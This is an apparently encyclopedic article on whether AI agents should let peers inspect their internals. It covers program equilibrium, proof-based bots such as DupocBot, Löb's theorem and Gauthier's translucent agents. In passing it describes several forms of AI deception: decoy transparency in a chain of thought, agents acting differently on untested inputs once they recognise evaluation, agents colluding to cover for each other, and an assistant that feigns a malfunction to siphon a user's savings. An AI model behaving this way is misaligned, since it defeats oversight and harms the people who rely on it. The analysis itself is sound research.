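# Strategic legibility and obfuscation of AI agents' internals

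## What it means to read another agent's internals

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. These agents have begun to deal with each other as well as with people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of agents already trade million-dollar assets and advise military commanders, though such groups were still rare when it was written. A person dealing with a stranger has to rely on reputation and guesswork. An AI agent can, in principle, also inspect whatever will produce another agent's next action.

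Strategic legibility is the choice by an agent or its owner to permit inspection of the agent's internals because of how others will respond. Strategic obfuscation is the choice to prevent inspection for the same sort of reason. Which choice works better depends on the situation, and first of all on what an inspection can establish.

### Internals, access and legibility

An agent's *internals* are whatever inside it produces its behaviour. In a conventional program, that means the code. An agent built on a language model also has weights (the numbers, often many billions, that training sets), activations (the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input) and, in many cases, reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. A *peer* is another agent of roughly comparable ability that has to decide how to deal with the first and, unlike an auditor, has its own stake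 in the outcome.

The vocabulary of access comes from auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines *black-box access* as the ability to put inputs to a system and study the outputs, and *white-box access* as full access to the system, including its weights and activations and the ability to train it further. There are many levels of access in between. In one that matters for dealings between agents, the inspector may run any analysis on the system but cannot copy its parameters. The paper classes source code, training data and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts the source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access and notes that the training data are typically missing from it. For dealings between peers, it is enough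 to distinguish a peer that sees internals from one that sees only inputs and outputs.

Access to an agent's internals is not always enough for a peer to predict what the agent will do. Internals are *legible* to a peer if it can work out the agent's behavior from them with the effort it is willing to make. Legibility therefore depends partly on the reader, as an example in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows. DefectBot is a two-line program that ignores its opponent and always defects. Its opponent in the example searches for a formal proof that DefectBot will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. With a limit of ten characters per proof, the search fails, because even this obvious fact can't be proved in ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, the search succeeds, so DefectBot is legible to an opponent with the larger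 limit but not to one with the smaller.

An agent's internals are *opaque* if they are not legible, whether by design, by accident or because the owner refuses access. They are *obfuscated* if somebody made them hard to read on purpose. Critch and colleagues use the term "spaghetti code" for programs too tangled for a reader to analyse efficiently, often unintentionally. Whether or not the tangle is intended, a cautious agent that cannot follow a peer's code can end up treating that peer as uncooperative, even if the peer would have cooperated.

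### Four conditions for relying on a reading

A peer that has inspected an agent and concluded that it will cooperate can safely act on that conclusion only if four conditions hold.

The reading must be *authentic*, meaning that the peer has inspected the real system and not a substitute. Theoretical work usually assumes this. In the formal set-up of Critch and colleagues, every agent has a valid copy of its own source code, and the opponent receives that copy under the rules of the game. No such rule exists outside the model, and Hammond and colleagues point out that those who deploy agents might claim to run one kind of agent while running another.

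The peer must also be able to *understand* what it reads well enough to derive a forecast without too much computation. The ten-character search fails this condition.

The material must also be *faithful*, meaning that it must describe what actually causes the behaviour. This is trivially true when the peer reads the code that the machine executes, but it may not be when the peer reads an account of the process, such as an explanation or a log. Casper and colleagues cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard for accurate explanations, which requires that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" or the system's process. An account can be fluent, plausible and even correct about the outcome without meeting this standard.

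Finally, the reading must be *lasting*. It must still hold when the agent acts, which may be much later than the inspection and under different circumstances. The owner may have retrained the agent or given it new instructions in the meantime. Or the agent may always have contained a response to circumstances that the inspection didn't produce.

Opinions differ on how serious this last problem is for black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists as one of their strengths that their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. A test does observe behaviour directly, without needing a theory of the mechanism, but only on the inputs that somebody tried. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that an agent can change its conduct on every input outside the test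 set without the tester seeing any difference. Testing can therefore deter bad conduct only if the agent cannot tell test inputs from real ones. They connect this with evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated. White-box access has an advantage here, at least in principle, because a peer that understands the mechanism can reason about what it would do on inputs that nobody has tried.

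### Four cases

**A program of ten lines or fewer.** CooperateBot, the two-line counterpart of DefectBot, ignores its opponent and always cooperates. A peer can understand it at a glance, and the code is faithful because it causes the behaviour. It fails on authenticity because nothing in a listing shows that it is the code being run. An owner can show CooperateBot and deploy DefectBot. The program's brevity doesn't prevent this, and may make a fake easier to write. If the peer had independent proof that these lines are running, and that the owner cannot replace them before the game, the program would satisfy all four conditions.

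**A language model with published weights.** The peer can download the model and run it on any input. It can also use the white-box methods that Casper and colleagues describe, such as using gradients (which show how a small change in the input shifts the output) to search for inputs that trigger failures, or training the model further to bring out dormant capabilities. These tests yield evidence, but the peer can't understand the model well enough to follow every possible case to its end, as it can with CooperateBot. Publication also doesn't show whether the agent the peer is dealing with runs those weights, or under what instructions.

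A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out in ordinary language while working toward an answer. Another agent can understand it easily, but it may not be faithful. Although the text comes before the action, that does not show that the text caused the action. An agent could write innocent-looking reasoning for others to inspect while a different computation determines what it does, which is called decoy transparency.

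**An encrypted program** is unreadable to a peer that has the exact file but not the key. The peer may be able to confirm, by comparing digital fingerprints, that the other agent is running the same file, but it still cannot understand the code. If it can watch the program run, it has only black-box access, despite having the file. The published weights fail the same condition, but they are opaque as a by-product of training, whereas someone encrypted the program to keep readers out.

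More access to an agent's internals does not mean a better reading of them. A peer with the agent's weights has far more of the agent than a peer with its chain of thought, but may well have less idea of what the agent is about to do.

### Legibility, honesty and predictability

Legibility concerns what others can find out about an agent without relying on its word, whereas honesty concerns what the agent says about itself. DefectBot makes no statements but is perfectly legible, and a peer that reads it learns that it will defect. Another agent might sincerely announce that it will cooperate, and later do so, while its internals stay opaque. Its peer cannot check the announcement, which may be no more useful for the peer's decision than a lie, because a dishonest agent would have announced the same thing.

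Predictability is closer to legibility, but it can be limited to familiar situations. An agent that has paid its bills in a hundred small transactions is predictable in small transactions. Whether it will pay when the sum is large enough to be worth stealing depends on what led it to make those hundred payments, which the payment record doesn't show. If the agent is legible, a peer can forecast its behaviour in a situation that has not yet arisen.

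Robotics researchers also distinguish legibility from predictability, though in a different sense. Dragan (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argues that legible and predictable motion are fundamentally different and often contradict each other. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, define legible behaviour as reducing an observer's doubt about which goal a robot pursues, and predictable behaviour as reducing doubt about which plan it will follow towards a goal the observer takes as given. For example, a robot with three possible destinations behaves legibly if its first steps already single out one of them, even by a detour. These definitions concern movements observed from outside, but one remark by Chakraborti and colleagues also applies to internals. A plan can be predictable even when the observer is wrong about the agent's true goal,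 since the agent may satisfy the expected goal in passing while it pursues another.

### Two games in which nobody can read anybody

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is the standard tool for analyzing why an agent should care whether a peer can read it. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. A player's *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff given the other player's choice. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing only its own choice. The *base game* is the interaction before either player can read the other.

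The best-known base game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with Duclaux and colleagues' payoffs. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and -1 by cooperating. Player 1 therefore does better by defecting in both cases, and so does player 2 by symmetry, which makes mutual defection the only Nash equilibrium. Both players then get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. But an outcome that is better for the players is not necessarily better for everyone. Duclaux and colleagues use the same table to model collusion, in which AI agents that should check each other cover for each other instead.

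The second game is a trust game from Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers handing it to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which the two sides split. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, it feigns a malfunction and siphons off the whole $150,000. Alice can also walk out. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

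| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | -100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the AI defects. If Alice trusts, her expected payoff is 25(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 25 − 125*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below one fifth. But if there is any chance that Alice will trust, Bobble does best by defecting for certain, because defecting when she trusts earns it 150 instead of 25. Alice would then lose by trusting. So in every Nash equilibrium Alice walks out, Bobble's AI would defect with a probability of at least one fifth if trusted, and both sides get nothing. A promise from Bobble to behave doesn't change this, because it leaves the payoffs the same.

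In the trust game, only Bobble is tempted to betray the other player. If Alice could read the assistant, and the reading met all four conditions, she would know whether to trust it, and Bobble would have a reason to build one that deserves trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players are tempted, and this knowledge is not enough to make them cooperate. A player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating.

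### Commitment

In the trust game, Bobble has no way to rule out its own best move. A *commitment* is a restriction on one's own future choices that others can see and rely on. Hammond and colleagues describe it as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is either impossible or costly. If Bobble could remove the right-hand column from the table, Alice would compare 25 with 0 and trust. Bobble would then earn 25 instead of nothing, even though it had given up the option with the highest payoff in the game.

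The economist Thomas Schelling made this paradox the centre of his theory of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. If the buyer merely claims that he will pay no more, the claim is not credible, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. His claim is now true, which makes it easier to prove than a bluff. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later traced the idea to his time in graduate school, before he saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

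The house buyer faces much the same conditions as the inspected agent. Schelling says the bet needlessly gives up flexibility unless the buyer can make it fully evident and understandable to the seller. The bet also may not last, because the seller can find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released.

Commitment also doesn't necessarily promote cooperation. Schelling's buyer uses it to take a larger share of a gain that was available to both sides without it, and if buyer and seller simultaneously bind themselves to incompatible prices, there is no sale. Hammond and colleagues add that whatever makes promises credible can also make threats credible. They mention ransomware, which becomes more effective if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment.

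A software agent's internals could themselves serve as the commitment, provided that a peer can read them. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who simply gives up defection ends with -1, because the other side still does best to defect and collects 3. The internals would instead have to contain a rule to cooperate if and only if inspecting the other side shows that it will cooperate as well. Two programs with this rule can keep each other cooperating, for a payoff of 2 each, in what game theorists call a program equilibrium.

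## Readable source code as a commitment

The argument that readable code can serve as a commitment has three premises. A peer reads an agent's code and bases its own action on what it finds. The code fixes what the agent will do. The owner cannot change the code afterwards without the peer noticing. If all three are true, an owner who wants the agent to defect has to write the defection into the code, where the peer will find it and defect in return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the owner then gets 0 instead of the 3 that a lone defector gets, and would have earned 2 with an agent that cooperates.

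The argument fails if any of its premises is false. DefectBot ignores what it reads, so an agent gains nothing by being readable to it. If an agent's program gets its move from the owner, a peer can read all of the code and still not know the move. And if the owner can swap the program right after a peer inspects it, the peer has learned no more than it would from a promise.

The usual case for defection compares the two moves while holding the other player's action fixed. When programs read each other, an owner who switches programs may also change what the other program does, so this comparison is no longer enough to justify defection. Game theorists took some time to accept this. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) recounts that in the 1980s Ken Binmore imagined players as computing machines that exchange full descriptions of themselves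 before they play, but still rejected cooperation as irrational.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. In the paper's set-up, two owners each submit a program to a shared machine. Each program receives the other's text as input and returns a move in the base game.

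Let U₁(π₁, π₂) be owner 1's payoff from the moves that result when owner 1 submits program π₁ and owner 2 submits program π₂. The pair is a *program equilibrium* if U₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ U₁(π′, π₂) for every program π′ that owner 1 could submit instead, and the same holds for owner 2. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, in which the owners choose programs instead of moves.

Tennenholtz's example is a program that Barasz and colleagues later named CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A program can refer to its own full source code through a standard programming trick called quining. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had each described such a program in the 1980s.

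Suppose both owners submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each owner gets 2. If owner 1 switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and owner 2's CliqueBot defects. Owner 1 then gets 0 if the new program defects and -1 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 2, so owner 1 has no reason to switch, and the same is true for owner 2. The pair is a program equilibrium in which both sides cooperate, although mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the base game.

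The same method can support much more unequal outcomes. Suppose program A cooperates only if its opponent's text exactly matches program B's. Program B defects one time in three against an exact copy of A, and always defects against anything else. Two thirds of the time A's owner gets 2, and otherwise -1, for an average of 1. B's owner averages 7/3. Yet neither owner gains by switching, because any other program would face certain defection and earn at most 0. If B's owner can publish its program first and can't withdraw it, the other owner's best reply is to accept the smaller share. Readable code therefore gives an owner who can commit first the same advantage that Schelling's house buyer had. Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind, called a folk theorem. Roughly, program equilibria can reach any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets at least what it could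 secure alone.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it only compares texts. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a single comment to a copy of CliqueBot makes the original defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two owners who independently had the same idea would almost certainly write different code, so their programs would defect against each other. An owner could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it. In practice, the owners have to agree on a text before they play. CliqueBot needs access to its peer's source code but never has to analyze what the code does, so it makes very little use of legibility.

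### A program that looks for a proof

A less brittle program would predict what its peer will do. It could run the peer's code, but if each program starts by running the other, neither ever reaches a decision. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by giving each program a small chance of cooperating without running the other, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that simulation can support a much wider range of equilibria, but that such programs can't reach every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's folk theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

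The alternative is to prove something about the peer without running it. The proof uses a formal proof system, which is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a machine to check every step. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It can express statements about programs because a program, like any text, can be encoded as a number.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs of up to *k* characters for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues studied a version without the length limit, called FairBot, and Critch and colleagues introduced the limited version.

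If the proof system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates. It defects against DefectBot because it finds no such proof, and it cooperates with CooperateBot if *k* is large enough for it to find one.

When DupocBot meets another DupocBot, both cooperate if *k* is large. This can seem impossible, because each cooperates only if it first proves that the other cooperates. A proof would seem to have to contain a proof about a proof, without end, and so could never fit into *k* characters. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and both programs would defect.

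### Löb's theorem

The explanation is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can also prove P itself. Critch and colleagues recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure whose success depends on whether the patient believes in it. By Löb's theorem, a patient who knows this and reasons as the proof system does will come to believe in the cure, so it will work.

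For two DupocBots, let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, each program finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. This implication follows from the two programs' source code, so the proof system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. The programs find that proof and cooperate.

In words, the reasoning behind the theorem runs as follows for this case.

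1. Let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referring sentences in arithmetic.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, and so can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. A proof that both cooperate causes both to cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both cooperate. But that is exactly the content of Ψ, so steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of Ψ.
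4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and it follows from Ψ that both programs cooperate.

The proof uses one sentence that refers to itself, so it is finite and avoids the endless regress of each program reasoning about the other's reasoning.

In symbols, write ⊢ X for "the system proves X" and □X for the statement, inside the system, that X has a proof. Let A be "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and B be "program 2 cooperates with program 1". Leaving the length limit aside, Barasz and colleagues first derive from the two programs' code that a proof of mutual cooperation would bring it about:

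- ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does
- ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by putting the two together
- ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each
- ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from the two lines above

Löb's theorem now gives ⊢ A ∧ B. With C standing for A ∧ B, the four steps in words become:

1. ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C)
2. ⊢ □Ψ → □C
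3. ⊢ □Ψ → C, because ⊢ □C → C, and hence ⊢ Ψ
4. ⊢ □Ψ, and hence ⊢ C

This derivation doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, which removes CliqueBot's main defect. Barasz and colleagues, who credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, note that it still works if the programs are in different programming languages, and even if they use different proof systems, provided the proof systems have enough in common.

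Real programs must eventually stop searching for a proof. Critch's 2016 paper gave a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose it can be proved within the system that, for all large *k*, a statement is true if it has a proof of at most *k* characters. Then such a proof exists for every *k* above some threshold. Below the threshold, two DupocBots may fail to find a proof and defect.

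The pair is also a program equilibrium. If an owner switches to a program that defects against DupocBot, DupocBot also defects and the owner gets 0. If the new program cooperates, the owner gets at most 2, the same as with DupocBot.

These results show what the programs would do if they finished their searches, but they are far from a practical method, because checking every string of *k* characters takes time exponential in *k*. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter to the theorem. If the first string each program tries is the right proof, both stop within a fraction of a second. But the owners must then settle beforehand where their programs will look, which becomes harder the more the two programs differ.

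### Results checked by machine

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory out in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over two months. Because the computer checks the proofs, readers don't have to trust the agents, but they do have to trust the ten definitions on which everything else rests.

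DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and defects only if it finds one. When the two play each other, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates at every search limit *k*.

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. CupodBot looks like DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, which suggests that the two must make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it would have to be the one that defects. But exchanging the words in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof system that both programs use. Duclaux and colleagues therefore built a proof system with one symbol for each move and an axiom that one symbol means 0 and the other means 1, without specifying which is which.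 Exchanging the symbols then turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length, which makes the symmetry argument valid. They have established the outcome only for that proof system.

The table gives the payoff to the owner of the row program when it meets the column program, for large *k*.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | -1 | 2 | 2 |
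| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | -1 | 0 |

No payoff in the DupocBot column exceeds 2, so an owner facing that bot can do no better than cooperate in a way DupocBot can verify, whereas an owner facing CupodBot can get 3.

Duclaux and colleagues then added four programs that test their opponent by running it against simpler programs. One of them, TitForTatBot, does to its opponent whatever the opponent does to CooperateBot. They let owners choose among all eight programs, at random if they wished, and computed every equilibrium. They found 21 extreme equilibria, in three separate groups. All the other equilibria are mixtures of these.

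| Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each owner | Extreme equilibria | Programs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
| 11/18 | 3/2 | 1 | CooperateBot and two of the testing programs |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | DefectBot, alone or mixed with one testing program |

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both owners choose it with a probability of at least one ninth. CooperateBot can appear in one only alongside programs that make defection unprofitable.

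### Mutual defection is still an equilibrium

The last row of that table is an objection to the whole approach. If owner 2 submits DefectBot, no program earns owner 1 more than 0, so DefectBot is a best response to DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium of the base game in which the players don't randomise remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't rule out mutual defection, which is what two owners will get if each expects the other to defect.

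One reply is that an owner who expects defection loses nothing by submitting DupocBot, and gains if the other owner has submitted it too. DupocBot earns 0 against DefectBot, the same as DefectBot does, and can never earn -1.

Duclaux and colleagues tested a related idea with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution. Programs in a large population meet at random in pairs, and a program's share grows whenever it earns more than the population average. They drew 1,000 starting populations at random from all possible mixtures of the eight programs, and every one ended in full cooperation. DupocBot made up between 15% and 100% of each final population, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

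The result depends somewhat on which programs are in the mixture. One variant included two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everything, even DefectBot, except a program whose text is exactly DupocBot's. This troll helps the defectors and hurts DupocBot, and the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. Adding two more proof-based programs to this mixture, including a cooperative one that the troll does not recognise, brought the share back to 100%. Hostile programs can target a program whose text is known and readable, though in these runs the damage was small.

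When LaVictoire announced the 2014 paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that populations of such programs would eventually drift into mutual defection. Where everybody cooperates, CooperateBot and DupocBot both earn 2, so CooperateBot can spread by luck. DefectBot earns 3 from each CooperateBot, so in a population of CooperateBots and DupocBots it does better than average once CooperateBots make up more than two thirds. The 1,000 simulation runs don't test this objection, because in replicator dynamics shares change only through payoffs, not by chance, and no program arises by mutation. The runs also subtract nothing from DupocBot's payoff for its proof search. If they did, CooperateBot would earn more than DupocBot where everybody cooperates, and would tend to replace it even without luck.

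Barasz and colleagues offered PrudentBot as a possible way to prevent this. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. It therefore defects against CooperateBot, which could then no longer spread unnoticed. The commenter replied that PrudentBots could themselves degenerate into FairBots, and that they fail to punish most kinds of exploitable program.

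### Small changes in design

Another objection is that the outcome can depend on details that an owner could easily overlook. Two CupodBots defect against each other when *k* is large, even though CupodBot seems kinder than DupocBot because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt and never exploits anyone. A proof that both will defect would cause both to defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. By the same reasoning, two DupocBots find a proof that both will cooperate, and so they cooperate.

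Specialists misjudge these cases too. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They left it as an easy exercise to show that this program cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large *k*, it defects against every program. If the program can prove that it will defect, it can also prove the statement "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", because the condition is false. It then defects because it has proved that statement.

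Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs they studied. Nobody knows the outcome of the other nine, which depend on whether one program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search of the same length fails. That question leads to an open problem in logic about how long a proof of a system's limited consistency has to be. Two of the nine pairings occur in the eight-program experiment. All populations reached full cooperation under one assumed answer for both pairings, and 95.9% did under the opposite answer. The problem affects PrudentBot more, because part of what it does is prove that searches fail. Whether two length-limited PrudentBots cooperate or defect depends on the answer to the open problem.

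DupocBot's cooperation with other DupocBots survives changes of language and wording and, to a large extent, changes of proof system. It also survives some uncertainty. Critch and colleagues analysed a variant that cooperates with probability *q* if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with a probability of at least *q*. Two such programs both cooperate with a probability of at least 2*q* − 1, or 90% if *q* is 95%. The sensitivity comes from the choice of rule, which an owner can make carefully. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions that cooperate by default until they see evidence of betrayal should switch to cooperating on evidence of cooperation before they reveal their inner workings. Otherwise greater openness could end cooperation that had depended on each side's failure to understand the other.

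### The assumption that the code is real

Every result so far assumes that the code an owner shows is the code that runs, and DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation depends on this. If an owner shows DupocBot but runs DefectBot, the DupocBot on the other side finds a valid proof that the program it was shown will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets -1. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both owners can change what their programs do without the other side seeing any difference, program equilibria in which the owners don't randomise yield nothing beyond the equilibria of the base game.

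Critch and colleagues argue that the assumption is weaker than it seems. Even to reach an ordinary Nash equilibrium, players who meet only once must somehow learn what the other will do, and players who can learn that could often reveal their commitments too. But once players have agreed on a Nash equilibrium, neither gains by breaking the agreement, so talk may be enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an owner who shows a false program to a DupocBot gets 3 instead of 2, so talk provides very little assurance.

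Tennenholtz's set-up avoids the problem because a shared machine runs both programs and gives each one the exact text the machine executes. The owners have to trust whoever operates the machine. Two companies that run agents on their own servers have no shared operator, so each needs separate evidence that the code it has read is the code the other is running.

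## How much a peer has to see

Program equilibrium assumes that each program receives the other's complete text. A peer will usually see less, such as part of the code, a set of test results or the name of the company that trained the model. Whether a commitment still works depends on which differences between agents the peer can detect.

### Gauthier's translucent agents

David Gauthier addressed the human version of this problem in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that it can be rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would benefit you more. Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) explains that Gauthier asks which disposition to have rather than which action to choose. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* estimates how likely the other player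 is to cooperate, and cooperates if it expects to do better that way than under mutual defection.

If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers cooperate with each other and defect against straightforward maximisers. A constrained maximiser then never does worse than a straightforward one would, and does better whenever the other player is constrained too. But people cannot read each other this well. Gauthier called them *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

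Suppose that exploiting a cooperator pays 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, and cooperating with a defector 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, it mistakes the other for its own kind with probability *q*, cooperates, and gets 0. In all other cases both players defect. The expected payoffs are:

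- constrained maximiser: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3
- straightforward maximiser: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

Both start from the 1/3 that mutual defection pays. The constrained maximiser gains 1/3 each time it achieves cooperation and loses 1/3 each time it cooperates by mistake. The straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 from each such mistake. Constrained maximisers therefore do better if *rp* > (1 − *r*)*q* + 2*rq*, which simplifies to

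*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

The same calculation with the payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and -1 from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma gives *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/(2*r*).

| Share of constrained maximisers | *p*/*q* must exceed, with payoffs 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | *p*/*q* must exceed, with payoffs 3, 2, 0, -1 |
|---|---|---|
| almost all | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 11 | 6 |
| 1/100 | 101 | 51 |

*p* and *q* matter only through their ratio. With Gauthier's payoffs, agents that recognise each other in 10% of meetings and fall for a defector in 2% benefit from being constrained, provided they make up more than a quarter of the population. Agents that recognise each other 90% of the time but fall for a defector 50% of the time do badly in any population. Becoming easier to read doesn't help an agent if imitators become equally convincing.

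This version of the calculation assumes that two constrained maximisers either both recognise each other or both fail to. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) extended Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation. With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers the cooperator's own payoff by 1/3 and raises the other player's by 2/3. The condition therefore stays the same when recognition can be one-sided, provided *p* is each player's separate chance of recognising the other.

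Franssen mainly objects that the argument applies only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Mintoff discusses a similar complaint, that Gauthier lets agents respond to each other's actions but treats their dispositions as fixed. If everyone chooses a disposition, the share of constrained maximisers, *r*, depends on those choices. Solving the condition for *r* gives *r* > *q*/(*p* − *q*). Constrained maximisers earn more above that share, so they have reason to stay constrained, but straightforward maximisers earn more below it. So as long as there are some mistakes, a population of defectors can sustain itself, just as mutual defection remains an equilibrium between readable programs.

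Two other objections have less force for software than for people. Mintoff points out that if two constrained maximisers each cooperate only when they expect the other to, both may fail to cooperate even if their dispositions are fully visible, because each may wait for the other. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers would be circular. CliqueBot avoids this circularity by comparing texts, and DupocBot avoids it with Löb's theorem. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier does not explain how a person internalises the disposition, but a program's owner can write the disposition into the code.

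### Deviations that a peer cannot detect

Gauthier's *q* is a fixed error rate, but an owner who can choose any program can look for the errors its peer is bound to make. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a *belief* about its opponent in place of the opponent's text. A belief is a probability distribution over all the programs the opponent's owner might have submitted.

Let τ₂(π) be the belief that player 2's program receives when player 1 submits program π, and define τ₁ likewise for player 1's program. If each belief assigns probability 1 to the program the opponent actually submitted, this is Tennenholtz's set-up. If a program receives the same belief whatever the opponent submits, that belief gives it no information about the opponent's choice, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the base game.

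Player 1 has *undetectable deviations* if for every program π that it might submit, every belief μ that its program might receive, and every move *x*, there is a program ρ such that

- τ₂(ρ) = τ₂(π), so player 2's program receives the same belief about ρ as about π
- ρ plays *x* when it receives μ.

Whatever player 1 seems to be running, it could be running something that looks the same to player 2 and makes whichever move player 1 chooses. The definition for player 2 is the same with the roles exchanged.

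Duclaux and colleagues' result about changes that the other side can't see now has a precise form. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. "Pure" means that the owners, in a program equilibrium, or the players, in the base game, do not randomise.

1. Take a pure program equilibrium in which player 1's program π₁ plays *a*₁ and player 2's program π₂ plays *a*₂. Let μ be the belief that π₁ receives about π₂.
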